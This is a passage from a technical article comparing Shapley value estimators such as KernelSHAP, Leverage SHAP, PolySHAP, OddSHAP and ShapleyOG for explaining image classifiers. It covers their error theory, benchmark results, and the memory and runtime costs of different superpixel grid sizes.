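$$z_j z_k - (1-z_j)(1-z_k) = z_j + z_k - 1,$$

which is additive. *Shapley Values* proves that paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact for games with interactions of at most order two, given any n − 1 independent coalitions and their complements. For such games, a sample large enough for a unique solution is also large enough for an exact one. The three-region game is not quite of this kind. Its single and pairwise effects add up to 0.7, and an interaction among all three regions supplies the last 0.1. If the intact image scored 0.7, the two pairs from the earlier example would give exactly the right values of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.05.

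Based on this result, the same paper suggests testing whether every choice of n − 1 independent pairs gives the same attributions. Agreement shows that the odd part of the game is additive, which is enough to recover the Shapley values. The paper's suggestion that agreement rules out all interactions above order two is slightly too strong, because some four-way interactions are purely even and pairing cancels them as well.

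### When pairing does not help

With pairing, m model runs provide only m/2 equations. Under the earlier approximation for the error, pairing reduces the variance if the even part of the residual is larger on average than the odd part. It increases the variance if the even part is smaller, and doubles it if the residual is entirely odd. *Shapley Values* proves that pairing never increases the variance in large samples, but it compares n pairs with n single draws, which use half as many model runs. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues acknowledge that pairing is not guaranteed to do better than unpaired sampling, although it did on all the datasets in their comparison.

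Paired KernelSHAP can also carry sampling error from one part of an image to another, such as from the main object to an unconnected background region. Permutation sampling, a different estimator, reveals the players one at a time in a random order and then in the reverse order, and averages the changes in the score. *Shapley Values* proves that if some players interact only in pairs among themselves and not at all with the rest, a single such double pass gives their exact Shapley values, however complicated the rest of the game is. KernelSHAP lacks this property. In a five-player example, paired KernelSHAP with 100 draws estimated the first player's value as −0.859, while the true value is −0.815. But each double pass of permutation sampling takes about 2n model runs, and in a ten-player example KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same number of runs.

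### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter regard KernelSHAP's coalition sampling as a heuristic. Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, uses leverage scores, a standard tool for fitting a very large regression from a sample of its rows. A row's leverage score measures how much the fit at that row depends on the row's own data. It is 1 if no other row provides the same information and close to 0 if many others do. For a row a of a matrix X, the score is a(XᵀX)⁺aᵀ, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse.

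Computing these scores directly would require all 2ⁿ coalitions, but the perfect conditioning of the full regression gives a short formula. After the projection, the row for a coalition of size s is √w(s) (z − (s/n)**1**)ᵀ. The curvature is 1/n in every direction the constraint allows, so the pseudoinverse multiplies by n. The vector z − (s/n)**1** has s entries of 1 − s/n and n − s entries of −s/n, and its squared length is s(n − s)/n. The leverage score is therefore

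$$\ell_S = n\, w(s)\, \frac{s(n-s)}{n} = w(s)\,s(n-s) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

Since there are $\binom{n}{s}$ coalitions of size s, every size has a total leverage of 1. Leverage SHAP therefore spreads its sample evenly over the sizes:

1. Run the model on the intact image and on the fully masked one.
2. Divide the remaining m − 2 runs equally among the sizes from 1 to n − 1. If a size has fewer coalitions than its share, take all of them and pass the surplus to the other sizes.
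3. Draw coalitions of each size at random without repeats, always together with their complements, and run the model on them.
4. Weight each coalition by its kernel weight divided by its probability of entering the sample.
5. Solve the least-squares problem with the usual constraint on the sum.

With 49 cells and the SHAP library's default budget of 2,146, Leverage SHAP draws about 45 coalitions of each size. Of these draws, 4% show or hide exactly one cell, compared with 23% of KernelSHAP's. When the features are single pixels, 2% of Leverage SHAP's draws show or hide less than 1% of the image, compared with about 60% of KernelSHAP's.

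The even spread matters because half-covered images have the most influence on the fit. KernelSHAP draws such images rarely, so a few of them can dominate the result. Leverage SHAP draws them more often and gives each a smaller weight, so all draws have equal influence.

Under the same approximation, with evenly spread coalition sizes and independent draws, the expected total squared error is 2H(n − 1)σ²/m, regardless of which sizes have the largest residuals. Sampling sizes evenly therefore removes KernelSHAP's worst case, in which a residual concentrated in half-covered images raises the typical error by a factor of 1.5 for 49 cells and by more for finer grids. This is consistent with Musco and Witter's measurements on tabular data, where the squared error roughly halved. If the residual is mostly in nearly empty and nearly full images, KernelSHAP's own sampling is more accurate.

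### The theorem and the meaning of γ

Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted misfit over all coalitions is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible misfit if the expected number of model runs is

$$m = O\!\left(n\log\frac{n}{\delta} + \frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}\right).$$

This budget is close to the best possible for fitting an additive function by sampling. The theorem assumes that the number of coalitions of each size is partly random. The released code fixes these numbers, and its authors believe, but have not proved, that the guarantee still holds.

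A small misfit is not yet an accurate attribution. A corollary translates between them:

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

Here ‖φ‖² is the sum of the squared Shapley values. The number γ is the misfit of the best additive game divided by the part of the game that its attributions explain. (It is a ratio, unlike the γ in Chen and colleagues' bound, which is a sum of squared residuals.) Because all curvatures are equal, it simplifies to

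$$\gamma = \frac{2H\sigma^2}{\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2},$$

where φ̄ is the mean attribution. So γ compares the linear residual with the differences between players' attributions. It is zero for an additive game with unequal attributions, and about 1.8 in the three-region game.

Musco and Witter found median values of γ between 0.14 and 0.40 on four tabular datasets with 4 to 12 features. They did not measure γ for more features because that requires the score of every coalition, but we can use the formula to see how γ changes as an image is divided into more players. Suppose a dog covers a tenth of the image and its players share the total of 0.8 equally. Dividing the dog into more players makes each attribution smaller, and the sum of their squares shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If σ stays the same, γ grows like n log n.

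The table again uses σ = 0.1. Its last column gives the theorem's second term, without its constant factor, for an error ‖φ̂ − φ‖ of at most a quarter of ‖φ‖ with 95% probability.

| Players | n | γ | Order of model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, 7 by 7 | 49 | 0.76 | 12,000 |
| Cells, 14 by 14 | 196 | 4.0 | 250,000 |
| Single pixels | 50,176 | 2,000 | 32 billion |

The factor 1/δ makes these figures pessimistic. The approximation gives about a twentieth as much, but both grow like n² log n. The theorem's budget is nearly linear in n only when ε is fixed, and keeping the accuracy of the attributions fixed requires a smaller ε as γ grows.

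With ε = 1 and δ = 5%, the theorem requires about 1.7 million model runs for single pixels, ignoring the constant. The misfit is then at most twice the minimum, but the corollary only bounds the squared error at 2,000 times ‖φ‖². Under the approximation, the error would be about 50 times ‖φ‖². Giving every pixel the same attribution would be more accurate, with a squared error of 0.9 times ‖φ‖².

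As with the earlier budget estimate, the growth is much slower if a fixed number of players carries nearly all the evidence. In that case, γ grows only like log n. The bound also doesn't reflect the benefit of pairing, because γ includes the even part of the residual.

The corollary bounds only the total error. Guaranteeing that every attribution is within a constant factor of its true value may take all 2ⁿ evaluations. Musco and Witter give the example of a game that is zero on every coalition except possibly one. Its Shapley values are all zero if there is no exception and not all zero if there is, so an algorithm may have to check every coalition to tell the two cases apart.

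### PolySHAP: interactions as extra terms

Leverage SHAP's budget is already close to optimal for an additive fit, so larger gains have to come from a smaller residual. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interactions to the regression.

1. Choose a set of interactions, for example all groups of two or three players.
2. For each group, add a column that is 1 if all its members are visible and 0 otherwise.
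3. Fit all the coefficients by weighted least squares, with the constraint that they sum to v(all) − v(none).
4. Divide the coefficient of each group equally among its members and add the shares to their individual coefficients.

In the three-region game, the individual coefficients are 0.2 for the head, 0.1 for the body and 0 for the grass. The interaction coefficients are 0.3 for head and body, 0.1 for head and grass, 0 for body and grass, and 0.1 for all three regions. The head receives its own coefficient, half of each pairwise interaction that includes it and a third of the three-way interaction, which gives 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.033 = 0.433.

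The conversion gives the exact Shapley values for any chosen set of interactions if the regression covers all coalitions. Fitting an additive game to v projects v onto the space of additive games. PolySHAP first projects v onto a larger space that contains this one, and projecting the result onto the additive space gives the same additive game. The method is therefore consistent, so its estimates reach the true values as the sample grows to include every coalition. Leaving out an important interaction makes the estimates noisier but does not change what they converge to.

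The main obstacle is the number of terms:

| Players | n | Terms up to order 2 | Terms up to order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, 7 by 7 | 49 | 1,225 | 19,649 |
| Cells, 14 by 14 | 196 | 19,306 | 1,255,086 |
| Single pixels | 50,176 | 1.3 billion | 21 trillion |

The sampling theorem for Leverage SHAP also holds for PolySHAP's own misfit, with the number of terms in place of n. PolySHAP must sample more coalitions than it has terms. Solving the regression takes time proportional to m times the square of the number of terms, or order n²ᵏm for all terms up to order k. For all three-way interactions on the 14 by 14 grid, the matrix of products between terms would alone take up about 13 terabytes.

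Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a PolySHAP regression with terms for all pairs of players. For the 14 by 14 grid, fitting 196 coefficients therefore gives the same estimates as fitting 19,306. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues extend this result to higher orders, showing that with paired samples, going from an odd order k to k + 1 never changes the Shapley estimates. The third order is therefore the first that can improve on paired KernelSHAP, but at that order the number of terms becomes a serious problem.

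### RegressionMSR: a model with a correction

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, avoid choosing the interactions in advance. They start from the maximum sample reuse (MSR) estimator, which estimates the sum over coalitions directly. It multiplies each sampled score v(S) by its weight in the formula for φᵢ, divides by the probability of drawing S, and averages the results. Every model run contributes to every player's estimate. MSR is equivalent to Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP and, like it, gives noisy estimates even when the game is perfectly additive.

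RegressionMSR applies this estimator only to what a fitted model f gets wrong. It relies on additivity, since the Shapley values of v are those of f plus those of v − f:

1. Draw m coalitions, run the classifier on them and split the results into ten parts.
2. For each part, train a model f on the other nine to predict v(S) from the list of visible players. The model is usually a set of decision trees, because there are fast exact algorithms for the Shapley values of trees.
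3. Calculate the exact Shapley values of f.
4. Use MSR on the held-out part to estimate the Shapley values of v − f, and add them.
5. Average the ten results.

The held-out data make the estimates unbiased. If the same coalitions were used for both training and correction, the trees would already have reduced the errors on them, and the correction would be too small. This simpler version is still consistent, because the correction is exact for any f when all 2ⁿ coalitions are used. When f is additive, this version is identical to Leverage SHAP, because the correction is always zero.

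For k parts, the theorem requires m ≥ k²n/(εδ) independent draws. If these are spread evenly over the coalition sizes and f matches the known scores of the empty and full images, the bound on the total squared error is about 2Hεσ_f², where σ_f is the size of the largest of the k models' residuals. The bound for Leverage SHAP is 2Hεσ², where σ is the size of the best additive game's residual. For the same ε, RegressionMSR therefore has a better bound when the trees predict the scores of unseen coalitions much better than an additive game can. The trees have to learn to do this from the sample, and they often fail when the budget is small. The factor k² also makes the required budget large, at 100n/(εδ) draws for ten parts.

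### OddSHAP: only the interactions that matter

OddSHAP, by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees to choose the interactions and then fits a regression on them, with Fourier terms in place of PolySHAP's columns. The term for a group T is +1 if an even number of its members are visible and −1 if an odd number are. Swapping the visible and hidden players changes the term's sign only if T has an odd number of members. The terms for even-sized groups therefore belong entirely to the even part, and the regression can leave them out.

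The algorithm first runs the classifier on m paired coalitions and trains decision trees on the scores. It then extracts the odd-sized groups with the largest coefficients in the trees, keeping enough that the total number of terms, including the n single players, is about a tenth of the number of model runs. Finally, it fits these terms to the odd parts of the scores, using one row per pair, and converts the coefficients into Shapley values.

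At the SHAP library's default budget, this allows 166 interactions out of 18,424 possible groups of three on the 7 by 7 grid, and 48 out of 1.2 million on the 14 by 14 grid. Because the number of terms grows with the budget, regression time grows like m³. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions for large budgets.

Like PolySHAP, OddSHAP is consistent because its regression always includes the n single players. But if m is below 10n, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees. When the players are single pixels, this happens at any budget below 501,760, including the library's default of 102,400. The trees have no correction like RegressionMSR's, and their Shapley values need not converge to the true ones even with unlimited data.

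Consistency is a weak guarantee at any budget practical for images. For 49 cells, it describes what happens as m approaches 5.6 × 10¹⁴. It rules out a permanent bias, but the error after 2,000 model runs still depends on how much of the odd part the chosen terms capture.

### Choosing coalitions during the run

The methods described so far fix their rules for drawing coalitions before the first model run. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the scores already obtained to choose the next pair of coalitions. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of every coalition and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The Gaussian process assumes that coalitions differing in few players have similar scores, and it learns how much each player matters for this similarity. *ShapleyOG* then picks, from a random set of candidates, the pair that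 should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

Their theorems show that, for fixed settings, a process restricted to odd functions and fitted to m/2 paired differences gives the same Shapley value estimates and uncertainties as a full process fitted to all m scores, and the same criterion for choosing the next pair. This reduces computation by making the largest matrix a quarter of the size, but the theorems do not bound the error after a given number of runs. The accuracy of the stated uncertainties depends on how well the assumption about similar coalitions holds.

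The time to refit the process grows with the cube of the number of pairs. Another step takes time of order n⁴ for an exact result, or n² with a faster numerical integration. In a test with 1,024 players, one for each cell of a 32 by 32 grid, the faster version gave the same results to machine precision and cut this step from 12 minutes to 14 seconds.

For single pixels, the choice of pairs cannot make up for having too few equations. The largest budget in the main experiments of Rundel and colleagues was 8,192 model runs, which gives at most 4,096 paired differences. With 50,175 unknowns, the assumptions of the Gaussian process alone would determine the estimate in at least 46,079 directions, much as the minimum-norm rule does for KernelSHAP.

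## Benchmarks against exact Shapley values

The proofs don't establish how large the error is for a real model, because that depends on the linear residual. To measure the error, researchers compare the estimates with exact Shapley values. They get these either by running the model on every coalition or by explaining a model built from decision trees, whose structure makes exact values faster to compute.

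### Where the exact values come from

Enumeration works for any model, but every added player doubles the number of coalitions to evaluate. At 1,000 masked images a second, all 65,536 coalitions of a 4 by 4 grid take about a minute per image. A 5 by 5 grid takes nine hours and a 6 by 6 grid more than two years.

Tree SHAP, an algorithm in the SHAP library, avoids enumeration by treating each leaf of a tree as a small game. Suppose the masked features take their values from a single reference input. A leaf with value c contributes to the prediction only if the partly masked input satisfies every condition on the path to it. Some features on the path may satisfy their conditions only with their original values, so they have to be visible. Others may satisfy them only with the reference values, so they have to be hidden. If there are a features of the first kind and b of the second, the leaf's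 Shapley values are

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{for each of the } a \text{ features}, \qquad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{for each of the } b \text{ features}.$$

With a = 2 and b = 1, the first two features get c/6 each and the third gets −c/3. By additivity, summing over all leaves gives the exact values for the whole model. The computation time depends on the number and depth of the leaves, so exact values are still practical to compute with a hundred features.

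Neither method works for a convolutional network with hundreds of superpixels. With 196 superpixels, there are far too many coalitions to enumerate. The network also has no leaves, and its score doesn't split into small games with a few superpixels each because its later layers combine information from large parts of the image.

Tree SHAP can compute exact Shapley values for trees trained to imitate the network, but those values may differ from the network's own. In their OddSHAP paper, Fumagalli and colleagues tested this approach on an image classifier with 16 players. Its mean squared error was 4.6 times that of RegressionMSR, which corrects the trees' errors.

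### KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP on tabular data

Musco and Witter compared estimators on eight datasets from the SHAP library, with 4 to 101 features. For each dataset they trained an XGBoost model, an ensemble of 100 decision trees with a depth of at most four, and computed the exact Shapley values with Tree SHAP. They ran each estimator 100 times at budgets from 5n to 160n.

Their error measure is ‖φ̂ − φ‖²/‖φ‖², the squared distance between the estimated and true attribution vectors divided by the squared length of the true one. An error of 0.01 means the estimate is off by 10% of the true vector's length. The table gives the mean errors at m = 10n for three of the datasets.

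| Estimator | Adult (n = 12) | NHANES (n = 79) | Communities (n = 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 0.0596 | 0.0542 | 0.118 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.0064 | 0.0077 | 0.0257 |
| KernelSHAP, SHAP library | 0.0104 | 0.0071 | 0.0231 |
| Permutation sampling, SHAP library | 0.0132 | 0.0057 | 0.0291 |
| Leverage SHAP, unpaired | 0.0425 | 0.0332 | 0.0672 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0042 | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |

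On Communities, with 1,010 model evaluations, plain KernelSHAP's estimates are off on average by about 34% of the length of the true attribution vector. The library's version, which adds pairing and avoids some repeated coalitions, is off by 15%, and Leverage SHAP by 12%. Errors varied widely between runs. Half of the Leverage SHAP runs had an error below 0.0092, but a quarter had one above 0.021.

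Most of the improvement comes from pairing. It cut KernelSHAP's mean error by a factor of 4.5 to 44 at this budget, depending on the dataset, and Musco and Witter found a roughly fourfold or greater reduction at every budget they tried. Replacing KernelSHAP's coalition sizes with evenly spread ones helped less. On the four datasets with at least 60 features, it reduced the error by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9, both with and without pairing.

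Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP has, on average, half the error of the library's KernelSHAP. That average includes small datasets, where the gap was sometimes more than tenfold. On the four larger datasets, Leverage SHAP reduced error by an average of 35% across all budgets, and by at most 32% on NHANES. These four datasets are the better guide for images with many players, although the models are still trees.

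The depth limit also makes these games unusually favourable to pairing. No leaf depends on more than four features, so these games cannot have interactions among five or more features, whereas a neural network can. Pairing removes the error from interactions between two features, so only interactions among three or four can cause error.

### Interactions and noisy scores

Musco and Witter found evidence that interactions drive the error by constructing games with 10 to 16 players and varying γ, the ratio of the linear residual to the differences between attributions. The error of all three main methods rose with γ, while the ratio of their regressions' misfit to the smallest possible misfit stayed flat, as the theorem for Leverage SHAP predicts.

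γ varied considerably between predictions of the same model on the real datasets where it could be computed. On Adult, a quarter of the predictions had a γ below 0.17 and another quarter had a γ above 0.73. A budget that is large enough for one input may therefore be too small for another.

These measurements also allow a rough check of the earlier error approximation. For evenly spread coalition sizes without pairing, the approximation puts the relative squared error at no more than about γn/m, or γ/10 at this budget. The median γ was 0.32 on a diabetes dataset and 0.40 on Adult, so the predicted errors are 0.032 and 0.040. The measured means were 0.033 and 0.043. This match is closer than one should expect, since the predictions use the median γ while the measured errors are means. On the California housing data, the formula predicts 0.030 and the measured error was 0.012, but 80 draws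 without repeats cover almost a third of all coalitions in that dataset.

If the formula also holds for Communities, γ is about 0.7 there, close to the 0.76 calculated earlier for an invented dog on 49 cells but far below the 4.0 for the same dog on 196 cells. With ten model runs per player and no pairing, the formula gives a relative squared error of 0.36 for the dog on 196 cells, so the error vector would be 60% as long as the vector of true attributions.

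Musco and Witter also added random noise to every model output, with a standard deviation between 0.0005 and 1. Leverage SHAP remained more accurate than the library's KernelSHAP up to a noise level of 0.1. From 0.5 upwards, the noise dominated and the two methods were close, with the library's version sometimes slightly better. An image classifier with a fixed fill has no such noise, because it gives the same score every time. If v(S) is an average over random fills, however, drawing only a few per coalition introduces noise that acts like extra linear residual.

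### Removing the randomness from the weights

KernelSHAP can draw the same coalition several times, and it then counts that coalition more heavily. Two coalitions of equal size should have equal weight, but chance may give one of them three times the weight of the other. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replace the number of draws by its expected value, given that the coalition appears in the sample at all. With paired sampling, the new weight is proportional to

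$$\frac{p_S}{1-(1-2p_S)^{L/2}},$$

where p_S is the probability of drawing coalition S and L is the total number of draws, including repeats.

They tested this on three tabular problems small enough to enumerate every coalition: an XGBoost model with 10 simulated features, a linear model with 20, and a random forest that predicts wine quality from 11 measurements. The best version of their method matched the accuracy of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% fewer coalitions. It needed 25% to 50% fewer than ordinary paired sampling.

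Part of the gain over the library comes from fixing an inconsistency that Olsen and Jullum found in version 0.46.0, which doesn't pair coalitions that contain exactly half the players. This affects only games with an even number of players, such as one with a player for each cell of a 14 by 14 grid.

Neither change is likely to matter much for such a grid. Under KernelSHAP's probabilities, about 7% of draws contain exactly half the players when n is 10, but only 0.2% do when n is 196. At its default budget for 196 cells, the library includes every coalition that shows or hides a single cell, and the remaining draws almost never repeat, so the corrected weights are nearly the same as the original ones.

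The experiment with the linear model is more useful for understanding images. The model has no interactions, but Olsen and Jullum used the conditional value function, which creates them when features are correlated because its fill then depends on which features are visible. The number of coalitions needed for satisfactory accuracy ranged from about 2,000 to 300,000, out of about a million, and rose with the correlation. An image fill that reconstructs hidden regions from their surroundings could have the same effect, even if it produces more natural images than a grey square.

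### OddSHAP and its competitors

Fumagalli and colleagues ran a broader benchmark on eight games, with 30 predictions for each. Six are tabular games with 15 to 101 features, for which Tree SHAP supplied the exact values. The other two explain neural networks. One is DistilBERT, a language model that classifies film reviews, with 14 words or word fragments as players. The other is a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. For the transformer, they divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid and enumerated all coalitions.

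The table gives the average ranks at about 100 model runs per player and the mean squared errors for the vision transformer and for Crime, a tabular game with 101 features. The errors are in the units of each model's output, so the two error columns are not comparable.

| Estimator | Average rank | Vision transformer (n = 16), error × 10⁵ | Crime (n = 101), error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
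| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.25 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| PolySHAP, order 3 | 3.25* | 3.8 | – |
| Trees without correction | 5.00 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 12 | 2.7 |
| FFD-RD | 5.75* | 53 | – |
| SVARM | 6.75 | 5.7 | 15 |
| MSR | 7.75 | 12 | 36 |
| FFD-RD, corrected | 8.50* | 6.8 | – |
| FourierSHAP | 9.12 | 490 | 190 |

\* These methods have results for only two or four of the eight games, so their ranks are not directly comparable with the others.

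SVARM estimates separate averages for coalitions with and without each player, and FourierSHAP fits a small number of Fourier terms. FFD-RD uses a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that interactions among five or more players are zero. The comparison does not include plain KernelSHAP, and the most similar method it includes is Leverage SHAP.

OddSHAP has the best average rank, but its advantage is much smaller on the neural networks. On the six tree games, its mean error was 4 to about 670 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. On the vision transformer it was 2.7 times lower, and on DistilBERT 1.7 times. RegressionMSR did slightly better than OddSHAP on both networks.

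The largest improvement was on Estate, a tree game with 15 features, where PolySHAP with all interactions of up to three players reduced Leverage SHAP's error about a thousandfold. It gave no improvement on the vision transformer, which had 16 players and almost the same budget, so the small number of players doesn't explain the lack of improvement there.

FFD-RD had the lowest error of all the methods on Cancer, a tree game with 30 features, but its error was 15 times that of Leverage SHAP on the vision transformer and about 20 times on DistilBERT. High-order Fourier terms may explain the difference. Fumagalli and colleagues estimated how much of each game's variation came from terms of each order, and found almost none beyond the fifth order in the tree games but substantial high-order terms in both neural networks.

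OddSHAP improves with more model runs because it can then fit more interactions. With 10,000 runs, its error was at most a sixth of Leverage SHAP's on all the games, including both networks. But 10,000 runs cover 15% of all coalitions for the vision transformer and 61% for DistilBERT. No practical number of runs would cover a comparable share of the coalitions for 49 cells.

### A newer benchmark with three image games

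Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG, which chooses its coalitions during the run, on 15 games with 13 to 111 players. Three of the games explain image networks: a ResNet18 with 14 players, and a vision transformer and DINOv2 with 16 each. The largest budget, 8,192 model runs, covers half of all coalitions for the ResNet18.

ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget, and it sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many runs. It ranked first almost every time on the ResNet18, but its average rank was between 1.2 and 2.0 on the vision transformer and between 1.8 and 2.5 on DINOv2, so other estimators often did better there.

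The time needed to choose the coalitions can outweigh these savings. When each model run took a tenth of a second or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than its competitors for the same total time. When each run took a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. A classifier that takes a thousandth of a second per masked image is faster still, so simpler estimators are the better choice for it.

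The 1,024-player game that Rundel and colleagues used to test their faster integration comes from QSAR TID11, a dataset of molecules rather than images. Exact benchmarks can thus have far more than 100 players when the model's structure makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. The decision trees in Chen and colleagues' image tests also had such a structure, but people rarely use trees to classify photographs.

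### From 16 cells to 196

The largest image-network game in these benchmarks has 16 players. A 14 by 14 grid has about 12 times as many, and a 224 by 224 image has 3,136 times as many if each pixel is a player.

Some of the tabular results carry over to larger image games. The regression's matrix depends only on which coalitions are in the sample, so a table with 101 features and an image with 101 regions lead to the same regression problem except for the scores. The tabular tests are therefore good evidence on whether there are enough equations and how the error falls as the budget grows. Evidence for pairing also comes from both kinds of model, since the games where Fumagalli and colleagues found that it helped include the two neural networks.

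The size of these errors doesn't carry over to image networks. The error of 0.0139 on Communities reflects the interactions in one set of shallow trees, and an image network with 101 regions could have much stronger interactions. The large gains from fitting a few interactions don't carry over either. The gains were smaller in the tests on neural networks with 14 and 16 players, at least when the budget was a small fraction of all coalitions.

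Extrapolating from the 16-cell image games to finer grids is also risky, even for the same network. Each cell of a 4 by 4 grid is 56 pixels wide, so a half-covered image still shows large pieces of the object. On a 14 by 14 grid, the visible pieces are scattered squares 16 pixels wide. The network may respond quite differently to these, and none of the benchmarks measures how the linear residual changes as the grid gets finer.

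For 196 cells, a very long sampling run could be an approximate reference. Under the earlier assumptions, with a residual of 0.1 and a total of 0.8, a million masked images would give a typical error of 0.00034 per cell. This is about 8% of the mean attribution and a twentieth of the error at the SHAP library's default budget. That is accurate enough to compare estimators at the default budget. The run would take 17 minutes per image at 1,000 masked images a second.

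The same run would not be a usable reference for single pixels, because its typical error would be 30 times the mean attribution. Studies of finer image explanations often use insertion and deletion scores instead, but these don't measure how far an estimate is from the true Shapley values.

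## Calculating what a coarser grid saves and what it changes

Some effects of a coarser grid follow from arithmetic alone. The number of players and the budget determine how much memory KernelSHAP uses and how long it takes to solve its regression. The definition of the Shapley value determines how a cell's attribution relates to the attributions its pixels would have received as separate players.

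### What the library keeps in memory

SHAP's documentation lists the arrays that its KernelSHAP class holds while it explains a prediction. `maskMatrix` is the coalition matrix, with one row for each of the m coalitions and one column for each of the n players. `synth_data` contains the masked inputs, `y` the model's outputs, and `ey` those outputs averaged over the fills. The regression also needs a matrix of about n by n numbers, called A in the algorithm. The documentation also includes a short teaching version that goes through the same steps with all 2ⁿ coalitions.

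At 8 bytes per number, the coalition matrix takes 8mn bytes and the square matrix takes 8n² bytes. The table uses the library's default budget, m = 2n + 2,048.

| Grid | n | m | Coalition matrix | Square matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 (single pixels) | 50,176 | 102,400 | 41 GB | 20 GB |
| 112 by 112 | 12,544 | 27,136 | 2.7 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 56 by 56 | 3,136 | 8,320 | 209 MB | 79 MB |
| 28 by 28 | 784 | 3,616 | 23 MB | 4.9 MB |
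| 14 by 14 | 196 | 2,440 | 3.8 MB | 0.3 MB |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 2,146 | 0.8 MB | 0.02 MB |

Halving the number of cells per side divides n by 4 and the size of the square matrix by 16. The coalition matrix shrinks by a factor of 15 in the first halving but only 4.5 in the last, because the fixed 2,048 runs make up most of the budget on coarse grids. When the grid is 28 by 28 or coarser, any ordinary computer has enough memory for the regression.

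The square matrix reaches its full size only if the user turns off player selection. With the default of ten selected players, the final regression is tiny, but the selection step must still process the whole coalition matrix.

The figure of 50,176 players already groups the three numbers that make up each colour pixel. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, treats every number as a separate player unless the user supplies a mask that groups them. Without a mask, a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 players. At SHAP's default budget, the coalition matrix would take 365 GB and the square matrix 181 GB.

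Better programming could avoid much of this memory use. Every entry of the coalition matrix is zero or one, so storing each as a single bit would shrink the 41 GB for single pixels to 0.64 GB. Musco and Witter mention iterative methods for solving the regression, which don't need to store the square matrix. So memory is not the fundamental obstacle to explaining single pixels. A program that fitted on a laptop would still have the sampling error calculated earlier.

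### The masked images keep their full size

A coarser grid doesn't reduce the size of the images the classifier receives. Each is still 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which takes 0.6 MB at 4 bytes per value. If the program creates all the masked images at once, the 2,440 for the 14 by 14 grid take 1.5 GB and the 2,146 for the 7 by 7 grid take 1.3 GB. In both cases the images need hundreds of times as much memory as the coalition matrix.

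The remedy is to create and run the images in batches. A batch of 32 takes 19 MB, not counting the memory the network needs for its own calculations. Captum's batch size setting defaults to one image at a time.

DIANNA's *Source code for kernelshap_image* builds all the masked images at once instead of in batches. DIANNA is a Python package that applies SHAP to images, by default with about 100 superpixels. It gives SHAP a row of 100 ones to explain and zeros as the background, then turns each row of ones and zeros that SHAP returns into a masked image. It stores these images in a single array of 8-byte numbers and converts the array to the model's format. For 2,248 coalitions, the array takes 2.7 GB and a 4-byte copy takes another 1.4 GB.

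The same code wastes many model runs when the user asks about several classes. For each class, it passes SHAP one background row and one input row. SHAP runs the model on every coalition once for each background row, and repeats the explanation for each input row. Explaining ten classes therefore takes 100 times as many model runs as explaining one, although each run already returns the scores for all classes.

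Using several background rows makes sense when they contain different fills. Averaging over 100 fills on the 14 by 14 grid takes 244,000 model runs, and a coarser grid barely reduces this number. Seldon's software warns users when the background has more than 300 rows.

### Time for solving and time for model runs

Building the square matrix takes about mn² multiplications, and Musco and Witter give the same order for the running time of the whole regression. The next table assumes a processor that does 100 billion of these multiplications a second, each with an addition, and a classifier that handles 1,000 masked images a second.

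| Grid | Model runs | Solving the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 (single pixels) | 102 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 112 by 112 | 27 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 56 by 56 | 8.3 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 14 by 14 | 2.4 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 7 by 7 | 2.1 seconds | 0.00005 seconds |

For the coarser grids, running the model takes most of the time, which Musco and Witter note is typical. For single pixels, solving the regression takes 25 times as long as running the model. Both times are proportional to m, so changing m doesn't affect which is longer. At these speeds, the two times are equal at 10,000 players. A slower classifier or a faster processor would raise that number.

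Going from a 14 by 14 grid to a 7 by 7 grid saves only 12% of the model runs at the default budget. Seldon's documentation also says the number of features has only a slight effect on running time, for the same reason. It reports some savings from grouping features, but without a rigorous comparison. To reach a fixed accuracy, however, the coarser grid needs about a twentieth as many runs as the finer one, by the earlier estimate.

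The default budget also differs between libraries. Captum's is 25 model runs, two of which are used on the intact image and the fully masked image. The other 23 give at most 23 independent equations. That is enough for 24 players, so even a 5 by 5 grid, with 25 players, has no unique solution.

### The game with groups as players

On a coarser grid, KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values of a different game. To define it, divide the pixels into groups that don't overlap, such as the cells of a grid. For a set C of groups, let

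$$u(C) = v(\text{all pixels in the groups of } C).$$

The classifier, the fill and the class stay the same, but u is defined only for coalitions in which each group is entirely visible or entirely hidden. The scores of the intact and the fully masked image also stay the same, so the Shapley values of u add up to the same total as those of the pixels. However, a group's value need not equal the sum of its pixels' values.

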